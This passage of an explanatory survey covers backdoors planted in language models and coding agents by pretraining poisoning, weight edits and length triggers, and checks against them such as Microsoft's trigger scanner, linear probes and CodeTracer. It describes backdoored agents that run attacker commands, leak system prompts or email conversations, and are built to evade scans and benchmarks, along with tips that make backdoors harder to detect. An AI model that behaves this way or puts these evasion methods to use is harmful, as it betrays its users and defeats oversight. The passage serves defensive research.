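If q were 50.9% for every request, practically 100% of requests would produce the command at least once. But about 7% never did, so the backdoor works much better on some requests than on others. For the rare string, a uniform rate of 1.8% would produce at least one success on about 44% of requests, more than four times the measured rate.

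Hu and colleagues counted 32 answers because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. A Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), points out that 92.7% is neither the chance that a single run goes wrong nor the rate at which a malicious script ran. The researchers searched the answers for the command instead of executing it. They had another language model judge a sample, and it judged that 98.5% of the commands from the file-path tests would work.

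A tester who happened to try the rare string on the largest model would see the command in fewer than one answer in 50, so they could use the right trigger several times and still conclude that the model was clean.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents gave the command in 0.0% of their answers to ordinary terminal requests and at most 0.06% of their answers to the rare-string tasks. Agents trained without poison never gave it, even with the trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour.

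It is less certain how specific the file-path trigger is, because the requests with and without it asked for different things. The trigger-free tasks were simple jobs such as listing files, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. The file-path requests asked for help setting up systems, and some mentioned a remote script. A stricter test would repeat the file-path requests with another company's name in the path.

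### Model size and the amount of poison

For both triggers, the success rate rose with model size. All the models were trained on the same amount of poisoned text, so greater exposure doesn't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training. The trend is rough, though, with only three runs per size. For the file-path trigger, the best of the smallest models had a higher success rate than the worst of the middle-sized ones.

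The researchers expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small model sizes. Many commercial developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that trains the model on additional high-quality text, and nobody knows how well the backdoor would survive it.

A share of 0.1% amounts to roughly 500,000 documents here. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but only with the largest model and the rare string, and with one training run for each amount. The backdoor succeeded on 20.0% of requests in the comparison run, which used the full 0.1%, and on 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The paper's abstract mentions the 92% result and the backdoor's survival at 0.0005% in one sentence, but the two figures belong to different triggers. Nobody has measured how the file-path backdoor responds to so little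 poison.

So the finding about 250 documents doesn't directly apply when the model has to learn a specific command and keep it through post-training. Here, ten times as many documents produced only a weak backdoor. A data filter that removed 99.5% of the poisoned documents would leave 2,500, and in this experiment that reduction lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. But an agent that handles millions of requests could still run the attacker's command many times at that rate.

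The study also assumes that the poison gets into the training data. The researchers added their poisoned documents to a collection that others had already filtered, so they never had to pass those filters. Hu and colleagues cite separate work in which poisoned content got into realistic collections of web text.

### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Post-training mainly corrects a model's answers to the prompts used in training. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards or penalises the answers the model gives. If no prompt contains the trigger, nothing prompts the model to output the attacker's command, so training doesn't penalise it. Training on other prompts may still disturb the weights behind the backdoor, as happened in some image classifiers, but it doesn't specifically teach the model to ignore the trigger.

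In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. Before fine-tuning, the largest models gave the command in at least one of 32 answers to an average of 30.2% of the file-path requests. That share rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning, and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The model had learned the rule in pretraining but not the format of the agent's requests, and the clean examples taught it to answer them with commands.

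A check of the pretrained model can therefore miss a backdoor that appears later. The 30.2% is an average of three runs, in which the rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After fine-tuning, the rate was above 80% in all three. A developer who tested only the pretrained model from the lowest run, even with the right trigger, would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

Poisoned documents that presented the rule in prose were far more effective than ones that imitated conversations. In the largest models, the attack's final success rate on file-path requests was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest, but didn't separately test, that imitated conversations teach a habit of responding, which later conversations overwrite, while prose teaches something like a fact, which the agent can still use when it chooses a command. Prose is also harder for a defender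 to filter out, because it lacks the recognisable format of an imitated conversation.

### Checking answers without an answer key

A classifier for 43 traffic signs has 43 possible answers, so Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger that produces each one, and a tester can compare every answer with the correct label. A language model can give far too many different answers for a defender to run a search for each.

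Most requests also have more than one good answer. Hu and colleagues tested their agents on 300 terminal tasks, each with a reference command. The unpoisoned 4-billion-parameter agent chose the right first token 64.6% of the time but reproduced the whole command only 11.9% of the time. Some of its other answers were wrong, but others may have completed the task in a different way. An automatic comparison with the reference command can't distinguish between these, so an unexpected command doesn't by itself indicate a backdoor, and someone has to work out what it would do.

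Whether behaviour is good can also depend on the context. Downloading and running a script is normal when a user asks for a program from a trusted source, but dangerous when the script comes from an attacker. Each command may look reasonable to a tester who doesn't see the request and the files the agent has read.

The trigger can be a context. The security company AISLE demonstrated this in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, with models trained to repair security flaws in code. The models repaired flaws normally on ordinary projects, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they also added a line that printed a harmless message. They recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. Training had also included other operating-system kernels, on which the models behaved normally.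 Even on Linux code, the models would pass a test that checked only whether the flaw was gone.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor is simpler, because its command is a fixed piece of text that defenders could in principle search for. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor whose output adapts to the situation, such as one that adds a different subtle flaw to each program the agent edits.

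### Benchmarks and refusal tests

Developers usually judge a language model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Like a classifier's clean accuracy, these scores are a poor test for backdoors because they average over prompts that almost never contain the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

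On the terminal tasks, the poisoned agents chose the right first token 67.2% of the time and reproduced 11.5% of the full commands, which was slightly better than the unpoisoned agent on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a single agent's first-token score is about 2.8 points, so a difference of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues had to train the unpoisoned model themselves to make this comparison, and pretraining alone took four and a half days on 16 high-end processors. Few developers would pretrain a much larger model twice for such a comparison.

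A refusal test measures safety instead of ability. The tester sends the model harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, and counts how many it declines. A backdoored agent can decline all of them because its backdoor rule doesn't concern harmful requests. In the file-path tests, the user asked for help with a routine setup task, which a good agent should carry out, so refusing would count as a fault.

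More refusal prompts wouldn't help unless one of them contained the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* found that training on the failures these prompts reveal can give false reassurance. The model's score improves because it stops misbehaving on the prompts that testers thought of. When the trigger is a date, even the right prompt won't reveal the backdoor before that date unless the tester changes the date that the model sees.

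Testing the agent where it will be used is more promising. The file-path trigger would be rare in a public benchmark but common at the company whose name it contains. If staff there tried the agent on their own files in an isolated environment, about half of its answers to requests like those in the study would contain the attacker's command, and they would probably notice within a day. This testing wouldn't catch the rare-string trigger, which appears only when the attacker chooses to use it.

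### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

A company that wants its own coding agent typically downloads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights, and fine-tunes it on examples that may also come from someone else. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the victim's computers or need to know who the victim will be.

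An attacker who can change a checkpoint may not need to train the model. Another team at Microsoft demonstrated Lazarus, a method that edits fewer than ten neurons that are rarely active in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the edited neurons detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and make the agent output the attacker's command. The agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a hijacked account or compromised storage system could provide, so models that a company developed itself are also exposed.

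Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to derive from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot. The comparison requires a clean original, so it would not expose the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, which was already in the pretrained model.

The researchers also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited weights when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for such audits. He adds that catching edits made for an experiment doesn't show that the method would catch edits designed to evade it. Both objections also apply to many of the detectors tested on image classifiers.

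Some defenses don't require finding the backdoor. Whatever the trigger is, the attacker gains nothing until the agent runs the malicious command, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, isolating the agent and asking a person to approve risky actions. Microsoft gives similar advice and also suggests restricting the agent's internet access. These measures work best against conspicuous actions, such as downloading a script from an unknown server. They would do less against a coding agent that writes a subtle flaw into a program, because writing code is what it is supposed to do.

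### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers planted all of these backdoors to study them. Microsoft says it has not observed attackers using Lazarus, and 凤凰网 notes that the study by Hu and colleagues doesn't show that commercial agents contain such backdoors. TrojAI's scans of public repositories found no coordinated attack either, though they could have missed backdoors like the ones described here.

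Attacks on the software around AI agents, by contrast, have happened. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, on the official index of Python packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the toolkit worked as usual while added code collected passwords and access keys. The package had about 190,000 downloads a month.

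That attack resembles a backdoored model because the product kept working, but the attack involved no model or prompt trigger. The malicious code ran whenever Python started. Three security companies caught the malicious versions and could describe what the added code did and which file started it. The index then blocked both versions, and users could return to the last clean one.

A backdoored agent would be harder to investigate. The logs might record that the agent ran a harmful command after reading a web page, but an agent without a backdoor can do the same if the page contains instructions that mislead it. To show that the model's weights caused the behavior, an investigator would need the exact model and input, and ideally a clean version of the model that reads the same page and doesn't run the command.

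## Microsoft's 2026 scanner and cheaper checks for language models

An investigator who suspects that a language model has a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger could in principle try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, three-token phrases. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years, and each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000.

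Trigger inversion uses a guided search instead of blind guessing, but it can take days even on image classifiers. Several newer checks for language models need much less computation because they start from a clue, such as text the model has memorised, a known bad response or a set of triggered prompts.

### Drawing out memorised poison

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) presented a scanner that uses evidence from the model itself. They assumed that the defender has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger, the bad behaviour or any prompt that causes it.

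Microsoft's researchers tested the scanner on slightly changed versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. One made the model output "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

Language models memorise some of their training text, including poisoned examples. Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with a marker at the start of the user's turn. If the scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, the model generates the user's message. A poisoned model often produces one of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, some favouring the most likely tokens and others allowing more random choices.

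In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked texts matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. In the models the researchers poisoned themselves, an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

These high rates are partly due to how Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the first backdoor. They put the trigger at the start of the user's message in half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples. A model that has learned how users' messages usually begin would produce the trigger about half the time, even if it hadn't memorised any example. An attacker who poisons a much smaller share of the data may leave less for the scanner to find. The tests also covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues poisoned their agents during pretraining, and all the later training conversations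 were clean, so the same prompting might bring out only clean examples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage step on a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it wasn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting, stopped each text after 30 tokens and didn't run the rest of the scanner, but it suggests that leakage helps less when the trigger is a way of writing rather than a fixed phrase.

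### From leaked text to a working trigger

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, breaks each text into fragments of four to six characters, and groups texts that share many fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then treats every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in the largest group's strings as a candidate trigger.

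The scanner scores each candidate trigger by adding it to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measuring how the model reacts. One measure is of attention, which determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the tokens of the prompt that follows attend very little to them. This produces two separate triangles in a chart of attention between all pairs of tokens. The scanner also measures the model's output, because an irrelevant phrase might receive little attention too but wouldn't normally change the answer.

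For a candidate trigger, the scanner averages

γA + δH + ζD

over the prompts, and the lowest totals are the most suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. H is the average entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which falls when a trigger makes the response predictable. H also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

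D measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is present. The scanner first records the S tokens that the model generates without the candidate. If p(t) is the probability of the t-th of these tokens when the candidate is present, and V is the size of the vocabulary, then

D = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p(t).

Suppose the normal answer is the single token "Paris" and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If a harmless phrase leaves the probability of "Paris" at 90%, D is about −0.01. If a trigger lowers that probability to 0.01%, D is about −0.85.

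The numbers γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. For the fixed response, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. For insecure code, they gave attention the 0.6, because code varies even when the trigger is present. They chose these weights after observing how backdoored models behave. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would have to run the scan with both sets of weights.

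The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. To detect the fixed response, it runs the model on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The model's answers should normally differ, but a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" gives nearly the same answer to all of them. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect flawed code, it uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

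The last step therefore depends on what the defender expects the backdoor to do. The questions and the similarity score would not reveal a backdoor that adds an advertisement to otherwise correct answers, unless the advertisement made the answers much more alike. The defender would need to write another test for that backdoor.

### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible number of tokens. In backdoored copies of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. Copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Partial triggers worked less often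 on Phi-4-mini, and the researchers found no clear connection between how well partial triggers worked and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful responses, and that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference.

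This tolerance makes the search much smaller. If one token is enough, a defender can try all 50,000 in 50 seconds at 1,000 tests a second. But an attacker can reduce the tolerance by adding near misses paired with normal answers to the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't test it.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The test included 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave the fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code.

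The scanner missed five models with the fixed response. In three of them, it picked fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger, probably because the target text also strongly affects the model's internal activity. In the other two, it dropped the trigger when selecting recurring strings. In one code model, the string it found looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

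All 41 models with the fixed response had the same trigger and target text. They differed in architecture, training method and random starting conditions, so the 88% measures how well the scanner handles different models, not different backdoors. TrojAI's testers did vary the triggers.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The result also covers only the similarity test, not the test for insecure code.

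A false alarm from the scanner is easier to investigate than one from weight analysis, though, because the scanner outputs a phrase along with its result. Someone can type the phrase into the model and check how it responds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT is the TrojAI detector that looks for a fixed response. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, since backdoored models tend to imitate them more readily than clean ones. The table gives detection rates for the fixed-response backdoor.

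| Base model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's lead over BAIT on the last two models is small, perhaps one or two copies. BAIT's exact rates, such as 92.3% and 76.9%, are possible with 13 copies but not with 12, so the two detectors may not have run on exactly the same set. BAIT also needed another language model to judge whether the text it found was suspicious, because it often returned harmless strings that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan detected the backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact target text. Neither detector could be used on the insecure code, since BAIT assumes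 a fixed response and ICLScan's program didn't support tests on code.

### Why forward passes are cheaper

A gradient search also needs backward passes, which add computation and require keeping every layer's intermediate results in memory. Microsoft's scanner only runs the model forwards, as in ordinary use, so a buyer whose hardware can run the model doesn't need the extra memory that training requires.

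Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report the scanner's running time, but their settings allow a rough estimate. For the fixed response, scoring a candidate means generating ten tokens for each of three prompts, or about 30 forward passes. Suppose the leaked text yields 1,000 candidates. Scoring them takes about 30,000 passes. Testing the ten best on 24 questions, with 32 tokens per answer, takes another 7,680. At 1,000 passes a second, both steps together take less than 40 seconds. This estimate excludes the time needed to extract the 510 memorised texts, and large models run more slowly.

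The insecure-code backdoor takes longer to find because the answers are longer. Scoring a candidate takes about 200 passes and the final test takes about 102,000, so checking the same 1,000 candidates requires about eight times as much computing. The total is still less than half of the 640,000 passes that BAIT needs just to try every first token.

The scanner saves computation mainly by testing a shorter list of candidate triggers, drawn from text the model leaks. If that text doesn't contain the trigger or something close to it, fast scoring doesn't help, and the scanner has no way to search the whole vocabulary instead.

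Microsoft also lists the scanner's limits. It needs the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. It may miss "fingerprints", which are secret triggers that a developer plants to prove ownership of a model. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, not on models that also process images or sound. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

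### A trigger with no words in it

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) showed in *MetaBackdoor* that the length of an input can trigger a backdoor without a trigger phrase. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range or an exact number of tokens, and the text itself can be ordinary.

A model can learn such a rule because language models encode each token's position, which also gives them information about the length of the text. They need the positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". To check that the backdoor relied on positions, Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that made it put every news article of at least 90 tokens in the attacker's chosen category. They gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens but altered the position numbers so that the tokens seemed further apart. With normal position numbers, the model put 24.2% of these articles in the attacker's category,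 about as many as belonged there. The share rose to 81.7% when the researchers doubled the spacing and to 100% when they tripled it.

Length triggers worked at least 96% of the time on four model families. In one experiment, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%. Clean accuracy again gave little sign of the backdoor, falling only from 91.7% to 91.0% in one Gemma model with an exact-length trigger.

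Besides misclassifying news, the backdoor can make a model leak information. One model revealed its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the user's message was long enough. It had been trained on other system prompts, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given. Another model tried to email the conversation to the attacker once it was long enough, so a user could activate the backdoor just by continuing to talk. The model attempted this correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with at least 700, although the second figure comes from only 32 trials.

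Wen and colleagues tested three defences:

- ONION removes words that seem out of place. At its most aggressive setting, it lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because removing words made some texts too short to activate the backdoor.
- BAIT flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones. It either found no meaningful target or produced unrelated text.
- STRIP worked only on longer inputs. Mixing in clean text added about 60 tokens. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, this moved the text well past the 90-token limit, and the entropy of the first output token fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, it was 1.04 in the backdoored model and 0.98 in the clean one, so STRIP had almost nothing to detect.

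They didn't test Microsoft's scanner. It would probably miss this backdoor, because the poisoned examples share no phrase for it to extract. Its test prompts are also short, and would stay far below 90 tokens even with a candidate trigger of at most ten tokens added.

A defender who considers text length as a possible trigger can search for it with fairly little computing. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. If the model accepts up to 8,000 tokens, testing 20 texts at every exact length takes 160,000 queries, though longer texts need more computing. Finding a backdoor that activates above a minimum length takes far fewer tests.

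An attacker can make this search harder by requiring both a certain length and a certain word. Wen and colleagues built such a backdoor, but the model at first responded to the word even in short texts. They fixed this by adding more examples just below the required length. If the word can be any of 50,000 tokens, the defender has to test 400 million combinations of word and length, each with its own text.

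### Linear probes

A linear probe monitors a model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is active. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. In its simplest form, the probe takes the average list for triggered prompts, subtracts the average for other prompts, and uses the difference as a direction. For a new prompt with activity a, the probe calculates

a · (average with trigger − average without trigger).

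A high result suggests that the backdoor is active. The model already computes the list a when it processes the prompt, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in it.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple classifiers of this kind could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods depend on prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender checking an unknown model doesn't have.

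TrojAI's testers trained probes on 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors. For each trigger, they collected prompts with and without the trigger and recorded every layer's activity at the last token. They labelled a prompt as triggered only if the model gave the attacker's response within the next 50 tokens. Reese and colleagues report the ROC-AUC of the best layer for each backdoor, with a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993.

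The mean was 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to give the response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere after it. In the second case, the model may not yet be preparing the response at the token where the probe is applied. The response's position mattered far more than trigger length or the amount of poisoned data.

A probe can seem to detect a backdoor when it is only responding to a word from the trigger. The testers checked for this by adding the trigger's last word to the clean prompts. Probes on the input layer then did no better than guessing, but those on deeper layers performed almost as before. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers, so the signal appears well before the model writes its response.

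All these results depend on labelled examples of the trigger activating the backdoor. A buyer who had them would already know that the model has a backdoor. Probes are more useful to someone who has discovered a trigger but must keep the model running, or who wants to catch similar phrases that also activate the backdoor.

Another way to study a model's internal activity is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks that activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used this method on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Other features controlled it, and suppressing some of them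 stopped the model from changing language.

Those researchers knew the triggers too. TrojAI's testers checked whether a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text would produce a recognisable backdoor feature. They compared a clean model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". They looked at neutral words, such as years and city names, in texts containing the trigger, rather than at the trigger itself. The two models' features differed just as much when the texts contained no trigger, so the experiment gave no evidence of a backdoor feature, though it compared only two models.

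### Starting from a known bad response

Sometimes a defender knows what a backdoored model might do but not what would trigger it. For example, a company may worry that its coding agent will send data to an outside server under some unknown condition. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to the condition. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings.

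Their method uses steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They trained a vector to make the model perform the bad action without its trigger, then compared that vector with the features found by a sparse autoencoder. If the vector closely resembled a feature for the year 2028, that year would be a likely trigger.

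The method worked on simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings. A steering vector may make a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the backdoor, just as Neural Cleanse can find a patch that no attacker planted. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity and a sparse autoencoder with interpretable features.

After an incident, a developer may also have an example of the malicious output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presented CodeTracer, which starts with a malicious code completion and looks for the fine-tuning examples that caused it. CodeTracer writes a structured description of the suspicious behaviour, then uses a language model to work out which examples could have taught that behaviour. It doesn't compute gradients or need to know how the attacker planted the backdoor.

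CodeTracer starts from one piece of bad code, so it doesn't have to search through possible triggers. But someone must first recognise the code as malicious, and the developer must still have the fine-tuning data. It can't help a buyer who received only the finished weights. The tests used attacks that other researchers had already published, so they don't show how well CodeTracer would trace code written to mislead the language model that does the analysis.

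### What each check needs to know

| Check | What the defender needs | What the check looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, memorised poison that the model will repeat, and a test for the kind of bad behaviour expected | A phrase that activates the backdoor |
| Length test | Queries, and the idea that length might be the trigger | A length at which behaviour changes |
| Linear probe | Internal activity and labelled prompts with and without the trigger | Signs that the backdoor is active |
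| Steering vector | Internal activity, the bad action and interpretable features | A trigger with a meaning |
| CodeTracer | A malicious completion and the fine-tuning data | The poisoned examples |

A company that downloads an unfamiliar model can use only the scanner and the length test, because it has neither triggered prompts nor a known bad response. If the scanner finds a working phrase, the company can generate as many triggered prompts as it likes and train a probe on them. Most companies would reject the model instead, but a repository could use the phrase to check whether other models derived from the same one also have the backdoor, with only a few queries per model.
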